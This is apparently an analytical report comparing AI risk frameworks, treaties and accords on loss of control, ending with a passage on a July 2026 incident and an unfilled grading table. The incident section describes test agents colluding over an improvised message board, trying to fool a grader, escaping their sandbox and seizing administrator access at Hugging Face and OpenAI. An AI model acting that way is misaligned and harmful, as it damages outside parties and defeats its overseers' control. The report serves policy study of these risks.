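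AGI is outside the prohibited tier, so a company could deploy it after formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. In practice this would be close to a ban, since the institute itself calls today's neural networks unverifiable. It argues that AI may soon be able to write programs that do the same work as these networks, along with proofs that the programs are safe. But someone would still have to write the specification. The institute wants proof that a system will never resist being turned off, but resistance could include persuading an operator not to turn it off, and it is hard to see how anyone would define that mathematically.

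The proof is also due only before deployment. During training, when a model could already escape, the developer needs just an approved plan.

RT4 depends on computing power alone, so a superintelligence trained efficiently enough to stay below the limit would fall in RT3, and a very large but harmless weather model would be illegal. The limit on use is roughly the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips at full speed. The institute does not specify whether this limit applies to each copy of a system or to all copies combined. If it applies to all copies combined, a chatbot with mediocre abilities could become illegal once enough people used it.

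### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, a non-profit research organisation, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

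The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. There are three limits:

- Training a model with more than 10^22 operations requires approval and monitoring.
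- Further training of a model that predates the treaty may not exceed 10^23 operations.
- No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.

The ban therefore starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties and a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. Between 50 and 100 models that existed in mid-2025 were trained with more compute than the ban allows. People could keep using those models, partly because many can be freely downloaded and nobody could recall them.

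Countries would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory. Before a monitored training run, the developer would have to show this body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

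Cheating would be easiest with medium-sized clusters. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. Below that, inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and police work by the government that might be cheating. The drafters therefore add short-notice inspections, whistleblower protection and continued spying by both powers. These would help, but a government determined to hide 2,000 chips might well succeed for a while.

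According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. The United States and China would each have a veto on the executive council. This would partly address Beijing's objection that China had no say in the terms of the American slowdown proposals. The veto also seems to let either country block a ruling against itself, although other members could still act.

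In the conference version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. They concede that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence that obeyed its makers. The halt could last decades, and they suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build it.

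The drafters admit that there is no political will for this yet. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then moving to information-sharing and advance notice of large training runs, and finally to binding limits.

### One laboratory for the riskiest systems

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a more flexible system. Their paper, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends a broad treaty on shared goals, to which countries would add separate protocols on urgent problems. The protocol on safety would have four tiers based on a system's assessed risk to the world:

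- **Negligible risk:** no common international rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence, under common standards that could include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system until better safeguards bring the risk down.

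AGI's place in this scheme depends on how well researchers can control AI. If they found reliable methods, few systems would need to be in the laboratory and none would be banned. But if AI's abilities grew faster than the means to control it, even the laboratory would have to refrain from training the most powerful models it could. A single laboratory is meant to remove the competitive pressure to cut corners. Control of that laboratory would be extremely valuable, however, so much would depend on the political council that the paper puts in charge.

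A scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would set standards, accredit national inspectors and monitor countries and companies. The paper leaves most of the details of monitoring and enforcement to later work. It also acknowledges that methods for assessing the risk of an AI system are in their infancy, and suggests that regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If three expert teams put the yearly chance that a system causes a global catastrophe at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, regulators would act on 1 in 100. The developer would then have a strong incentive to argue that the third team's estimate was unreasonable.

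| | Future of Life Institute | MIRI | CIGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger for prohibition** | Computing power | Computing power, and research towards superintelligence | Assessed risk |
| **Is AGI allowed?** | Yes, with formal proof | The halt is meant to come before AGI that could automate AI research | Depends on its risk |
| **Who checks** | National authorities | An international body, with American and Chinese inspectors | An international agency and accredited national bodies |
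| **What would lift the ban** | An international agreement to raise the cap | Proven alignment methods and a cautious joint project | Adequate safety and control |

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, does not use tiers. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute organised the statement and that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, also signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. One copy of the statement has 71,390 signatures.

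The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody lifts before there is:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions have to hold. A company that proved it could control a superintelligence would still need public support, and the public might refuse if only the company's directors controlled it. The second condition therefore also covers the danger of concentrated power.

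The statement does not specify how large a consensus must be, which scientists count, or which country's public has to agree. That is normal for a petition, and the vagueness probably helped such different people to sign it, but a regulator could not apply it as written. MIRI's conditions for ending its proposed halt are one attempt to spell out the requirement for scientific consensus. On public agreement, thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, so the public currently supports the ban.

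### Measuring the three properties

The Future of Life Institute's tiers work only if a regulator can determine whether a system is autonomous, general and intelligent. Autonomy depends partly on how people set the system up. Suppose an accounting firm uses a highly capable general model to pay invoices. If an employee approves every payment, the system has only two of the properties and belongs in RT2. If the model pays everything and sends a monthly summary, it has all three and belongs in RT3. Rewarding the firm for keeping a person involved is reasonable, but an employee who approves 400 payments an hour provides little oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, likewise says that human oversight in general counts only if the person can really exercise judgement.

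A regulator could avoid this by grading what the model can do unsupervised, regardless of the customer's arrangements. Testers already measure the length of tasks a model can complete by itself, as in METR's sample tiers for the European Code, so autonomy is probably easier to measure than the institute's definition suggests.

Generality is harder to define. The institute considers MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, strongly general, but not image generators. MuZero also counts as intelligent, so it would be in RT2 with o3, and its developer would have to register it even though it can do little harm. The difficulty of defining generality matters less for the systems people worry about, because hardly anyone disputes that the leading language models are general.

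The more serious difficulty is with intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI abilities as "jagged", excellent on some tasks and surprisingly poor on others, and warns that tests often predict real-world performance poorly. If a model matches experts in 60 of 100 fields, its developer can argue that this is not yet "a broad range", and the institute does not say how many fields would be enough. In its published answers to objections, the institute argues that AGI is near, unnecessary and uncontrollable, but does not explain how to measure it.

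The federation recommends stricter rules for systems with advanced abilities, broad access or weak safeguards, and proposes no separate tier for AGI. This also has a political advantage, because people who think superintelligence is hype could support it. The drawback is that "advanced" needs defining as much as "general" does.

### Computing power as a substitute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than computing power, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing operations can be counted, although developers keep learning to do more with fewer of them. The drafters use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

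More efficient training methods would quickly undermine a fixed limit. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. If efficiency kept tripling each year, after four years a developer could match the same model with 1/81 of the operations, and the 16 chips could train it in about nine days. A single discovery can also speed up this progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

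MIRI would therefore restrict research as well. The treaty would ban or control work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and the technical body could lower the limits as needed. The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their logic is sound, but restricting research makes the proposal much more intrusive than a limit on computing power might suggest. An entirely new approach to AI that needed few chips could also still defeat it.

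The Future of Life Institute's cap has no such support. Its scheme lets countries raise the cap but has no provision for lowering it, and it does not restrict research into efficiency. After four years at the same rate of progress, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^27-operation model with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the cap. The rules for RT3 would then be the public's only protection against a system the institute had meant to prohibit.

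### Useful agents in the strictest tiers

In February 2025 the institute's most advanced example, o3, was only in RT2. An agent that runs on a leading 2026 model and repairs a company's software overnight, unsupervised, plausibly has all three properties. That would put it in RT3, and its developer could not sell it without a kind of formal proof that nobody knows how to produce.

The institute would regard this as intended. It argues that "Tool AI", meaning controllable AI designed for specific problems, can deliver almost all the benefits that companies promise from AGI, including better cancer diagnosis and safer roads. AlphaFold is good evidence for that in science. The argument is weaker for office work, where an agent is valuable largely because it can handle whatever comes up without supervision. The scheme would still allow such agents if someone approved their important actions,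 but customers would lose some convenience.

Under CIGI's scheme, the same agent might need only a licence, since its tier depends on its risk. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using an existing agent but stop developers from training a successor with more than 10^24 operations. The technical body could grant exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

Allowing existing models made more sense when MIRI published its draft in November 2025 than it did a year later. Scher and colleagues wrote that the halt had to come before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, because such a model could find efficiencies that would defeat the limits. By November 2026, Anthropic had reportedly told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. If such models already exist, the drafters' reasoning implies that a treaty would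 also have to control how people use them. Scher and colleagues expected that to require more invasive measures than any in their draft.

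## Frameworks that omit loss of control or name it without a tier

Many risk frameworks have no tier for loss of control. South Korea's AI law mostly grades systems by where people use them, and the best-known American and British documents focus on harms that officials already know how to assess. Of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, only xAI had made loss of control a separate category by December 2025. Two political agreements from autumn 2026 promise safeguards against AI that acts outside its developers' control, but neither sets a threshold at which a company must act.

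### South Korea's high-impact sectors

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. OhmyNews reports that it centres on ten "high-impact" areas, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. It classifies systems by what they are used for, as the use-based levels of the EU's AI Act do. Companies that offer high-impact systems have to manage the risks, explain the results and have people supervise the systems.

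The implied reason is that most people will encounter AI when it helps decide whether they get a loan, a job or a treatment. A bank's use of a model to judge loan applications is high-impact. The model's developer might also use it to write the software that monitors other models. That use would normally fall outside the ten areas, although it gives the model far more opportunity to undermine human control.

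The Act separately requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. A developer could include loss of control in that assessment, but the Act neither lists it nor assigns it a risk level.

OhmyNews objects that a law organised by sector can't regulate AI that moves between sectors. For example, one agent could order a hospital's supplies, book the lorries and arrange the credit, working across healthcare, logistics and finance. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has been working with Singapore on principles for managing such agents, but South Korea has no national system for their identities, permissions and retirement. The high-impact category has had little use so far, with just over ten requests to the science ministry to confirm whether a system belongs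 in it. The ministry aims to revise its guidelines by January 2027.

### Known harms in America and Britain

The AI Risk Management Framework, which America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, has no tiers. It is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks but omits loss of control. The listed risks range from confident false answers and leaks of personal data to help with chemical or biological weapons. The nearest entry to loss of control covers how people and AI work together. It includes relying too much on a system, which is one way passive loss of control could begin.

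NIST explained that the profile covers only risks for which there was already empirical evidence and leaves out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. That rule was defensible in 2024, but it is a poor reason to omit loss of control now that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. If NIST applied the same rule today, it would probably have to add at least the milder forms of loss of control.

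The general framework is better suited to loss of control than the newer profile. It says organisations should be able to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and should stop development safely where catastrophic risks are present. But it has no severity scale, so each organisation must decide for itself what counts as catastrophic.

For Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst case for each kind of emergency, then grade its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The January 2025 edition covers pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, among other things, but has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy or national security, and did not place chronic risks on its grid of likelihood and impact.

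That treatment suits a gradual loss of control reasonably well, but not a sudden escape, which would be an emergency like the others. A plausible reason for the omission is that officials need a concrete scenario and a usable estimate before they can plan, and experts' estimates for loss of control differ enormously. Low probability can't be the reason, since the register includes events that officials consider very unlikely. The British government does address the danger elsewhere, through its AI Security Institute, which tests whether models can get out of sandboxes.

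### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the versions current that month. The table covers five of the largest companies and Naver, a South Korean internet company whose framework names loss of control although South Korean law does not.

| | Closest danger to loss of control | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
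|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **xAI** | Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Microsoft** | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Amazon** | Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| **NVIDIA** | None, though a model's autonomy affects its rating | No | No | Yes |
| **Naver** | Loss of control | No | Yes | No |

The two companies that name loss of control are among the three in the table that set no conditions for halting development. Companies that name this risk have particular reason to set such conditions, because a model can escape before release.

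California's SB 53 took effect weeks after these versions, so a company's later documents may cover loss of control even if its 2025 framework did not.

Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, all of which concern cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical level and the company can't reduce the risk. But under this version of the framework, a model could resist shutdown and deceive its testers without coming any closer to the critical level.

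Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as OpenAI's document, grades each tracked ability as low, medium, high or critical. Its category of advanced autonomy comes fairly close to loss of control, since a model must be able to act on its own before it can act against people. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is narrower. It would catch a model that was about to speed up AI development, but perhaps not one that was mediocre at research and very good at evading monitoring.

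NVIDIA's framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination as risks. It assigns each model a risk category based on the model's abilities, intended use and autonomy. Autonomy can therefore raise the category, but the framework does not cover what a model might do with that autonomy.

### A benchmark score as a limit

xAI's framework of August 2025 had the most unusual limit for loss of control, because it was a score on a public test. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The test first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by having it act as the press officer of a company with an embarrassing secret. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, so the test separates dishonesty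 from ignorance.

An outsider can run such a test and check the result, which isn't possible for most of the thresholds at other companies. Honesty is also relevant, because a model is hard to correct if people can't trust its account of what it did. But the limit was so lenient that a model that lied in 499 of 1,000 cases would have passed. The test also measured a model's tendency to lie rather than its abilities, so a model could tell the truth in every case and still be capable of copying itself to another server. A model could also recognise the benchmark and behave well only while being tested.

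xAI's earlier draft had included specific capability thresholds, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and in August it published the final framework without them. That sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it is what one would expect to see if it had. METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, presumably because it includes limits based on benchmarks.

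### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four groups with equal weight:

- **Risk identification:** finding the dangers and working out how each could lead to harm.
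- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** choosing safeguards and checking that they work.
- **Risk governance:** dividing responsibility, arranging audits and informing the public.

One researcher first scored the criteria in three of the groups, another scored those in governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it has decent information but important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria took 780 judgements, each with a published explanation.

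Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 11%, 10% and 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are for the 2025 documents, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored, version 2.2.

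The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion, so companies could do much better using practices that already exist. The exception is risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes tiers and thresholds, where copying the best answers would yield only 28%. The industry seems not to know how to do this part well, or at least no company has written down how.

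The median score for risk identification was 16%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of danger, and most did not explain why they chose those and not others. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. This matters for loss of control because a model may find a way around its safeguards that its developer never thought to test.

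Cohere was an exception in explaining its omission. It left out risks from autonomy and self-replication because it considered studies of them methodologically immature and often lacking a clear threat model. OpenAI made a similar argument when it moved replication to its research categories. Immature methods are a good reason to distrust a precise threshold but a weaker reason to leave out the risk entirely, since a company could still describe a scenario and commit to watching for it.

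The total score is a poor measure of how well a framework covers loss of control. Meta, which omitted it, finished ahead of Google DeepMind, which had levels for misalignment. This was partly because Meta described in detail how its chosen disasters could happen, for which it got the highest mark, 41%. One of its scenarios is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. A model that can do this for a criminal could presumably also do it unasked, so some dangerous models might reach Meta's cyber threshold anyway. But the resulting safeguards could be the wrong ones if they only stopped customers from making the request.

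OpenAI got the highest mark for covering known risks, 63%, largely because it breaks autonomy down into four abilities. Stelling and colleagues call these "tracked subcategories", but all four are among OpenAI's research categories, which have no levels. Naming these dangers fairly earns credit under identification, but the mark doesn't cover what happens when a model reaches one of them.

The assessors found safeguards for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Companies usually described open research questions instead of measures they would take. This helps to explain why so few had a tier for loss of control, since a tier must come with a safeguard.

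The assessment has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers what companies wrote, but they may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it is set too high to be triggered.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm sees the accord as a move in the other direction, towards companies policing themselves.

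Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* does not mention loss of control by name. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes the incidents of that summer very well. This wording doesn't obviously cover a model that refuses to shut down on a computer it is allowed to use, or one that deceives its evaluators, although a company that took seriously the promise to monitor alignment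 would look for both.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Suppose two companies each find that a model has switched off its activity log in 2 of 1,000 trials. One auditor could call this a minor fault and the other a reason to stop training, and both companies would have kept their commitments. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might eventually reduce such differences. They also accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

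Despite its title, the accord does not put superintelligence in a tier. An executive order issued the same day, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as far as the law permits. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which adopts the existing legal definition of AI. The new term therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including a program that suggests films.

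This could cause confusion if Congress takes up the bills to ban or restrict superintelligence in the usual sense. The order also asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November, and for advice on whether that definition should go beyond the current definition of AI. A narrower definition could still make the term somewhat useful in a risk framework. An interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

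### The Paris declaration

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, names loss of control. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on dangerous misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

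The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had since joined. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits in Washington six weeks earlier, so their absence probably isn't a rejection of audits as such.

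Developers made several promises that bear on loss of control. They will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate", and build in ways to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all began before or outside a normal release. But the shutdown promise doesn't cover a copy that has escaped to somebody else's servers. No company could honestly promise to switch off such a copy, which is a good argument for stronger promises to prevent escape.

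The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires nothing of them in countries that have no such standards.

The passage on incidents is more useful. It covers "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm, so it could include near misses that SB 53 leaves out because nobody was hurt. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing this information and of classifying incidents the same way. Governments did commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

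The declaration doesn't define loss of control, and it sets no levels and no limit that would oblige a company to stop. Stanciuc notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The common framework would be the natural place for levels. The signatories want to build it on existing frameworks, but these differ widely, so they would have to choose between them. OpenAI has three exploratory tiers for loss of control, while Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI that triggers no automatic halt. Several signatory companies have never published a framework. The declaration sets no deadline for choosing.

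## How the frameworks would grade the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems. There are no reports of injuries and no sign of damage near the amounts that American law treats as catastrophic, so the incident rates low on scales that measure harm. It rates much higher on scales that measure ability. It is harder to place on a scale for loss of control, because the agents did limited damage but acted for days without OpenAI knowing.

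### The test and the attack

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

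The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to obtain a secret code, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting one particular flaw. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without some of its usual safeguards. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these 198 account for 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

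From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. They should have had no contact with one another, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that many agents shared, and others replied. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

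According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this grader, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check.

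They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

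The agents reached the public internet and found both login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed and weaknesses in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. They went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to private source code, but the change never went live. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster there.

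### Who noticed, and how it ended

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. The table lists the main ones from OpenAI's account.

| Date | Signal | Response |
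|---|---|---|
| **Around 26 May** | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| **27 June** | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the internal network | On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test |
| **4–5 July** | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
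| **16 July** | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| **19 July** | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, stopped the test and began containment |

The main attack faded before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck. OpenAI says the monitor it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

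The independent investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but set the scope and could redact non-public information. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

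### Three degrees of loss of control

Most of the frameworks grade a model or its use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, instead grade the loss of control itself. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
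- **Strict loss of control:** an event that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Two measures, severity and persistence, separate them. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires stopping both the AI system and whatever process it has started. For example, if an AI system released a dangerous virus, its operators might switch off the system within a minute, but the epidemic would continue.

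To see what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system would cause harm and that fitted at least one of four definitions, including those in the European Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They took existing estimates for six of these and made rough calculations for the rest. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and four, all human extinction, were Strict.

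Stix and colleagues put the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. They took this figure from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They do not count anything below the line as loss of control in the proper sense, because none of their 12 scenarios fell there.

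That is weak support for the limit. The cheapest scenario cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the limit, so the same 12 scenarios would fit a limit of $10 billion just as well. Researchers also tend to choose dramatic examples when they write about catastrophes, so the lack of small scenarios may reflect that preference rather than where loss of control begins. The government assessment also used a limit of $100 million for attacks on physical infrastructure, and choosing that limit instead would have moved many events up a degree.

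A further problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures. They converted it to a score from 0 to 100 with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion gives a score of 62, and a cost of $50 million gives 52. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 28-fold difference in cost changes the score by only ten points. Each event also gets the same score for severity as for persistence, so both axes of the graph show the same measurement, and the graph can't show an event that does little damage but is hard to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, calls the categories approximate.

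### How control failed by degrees

Engineers in safety-critical industries can also study such events using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A controller watches a process through sensors, forms a picture of what is happening, and acts to keep the process within set limits. Control is lost when the process goes outside those limits. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for ways each link could fail.

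Barrett and colleagues did not analyse the Hugging Face incident, but their approach fits it fairly well. OpenAI's staff were the controller, the security alerts were their sensors, and they could act by stopping the test. In June the sensors worked and staff could have stopped the test, but they misjudged what the agents' activity meant. In early July they acted on the part of the problem they understood, a compromised service, and then restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. After 8 July the sensors failed too, and OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July.

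This kind of analysis is more useful than a tier for deciding what to repair, although it doesn't produce one. It also explains how control can fail even if every AI system does exactly what it was trained to do, a possibility that Barrett and colleagues emphasise. But their published framework deals with a simple control system and leaves systems with multiple agents for later work. Analysing 1,200 agents that give each other orders would need a more complicated map.

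### The grades

The grades in this table are the author's interpretations, not official rulings. Some frameworks grade systems rather than incidents. China's framework does not apply to OpenAI's tests, so its grade is for a hypothetical similar system at a Chinese company.

| Framework | Author's reading | Reason | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
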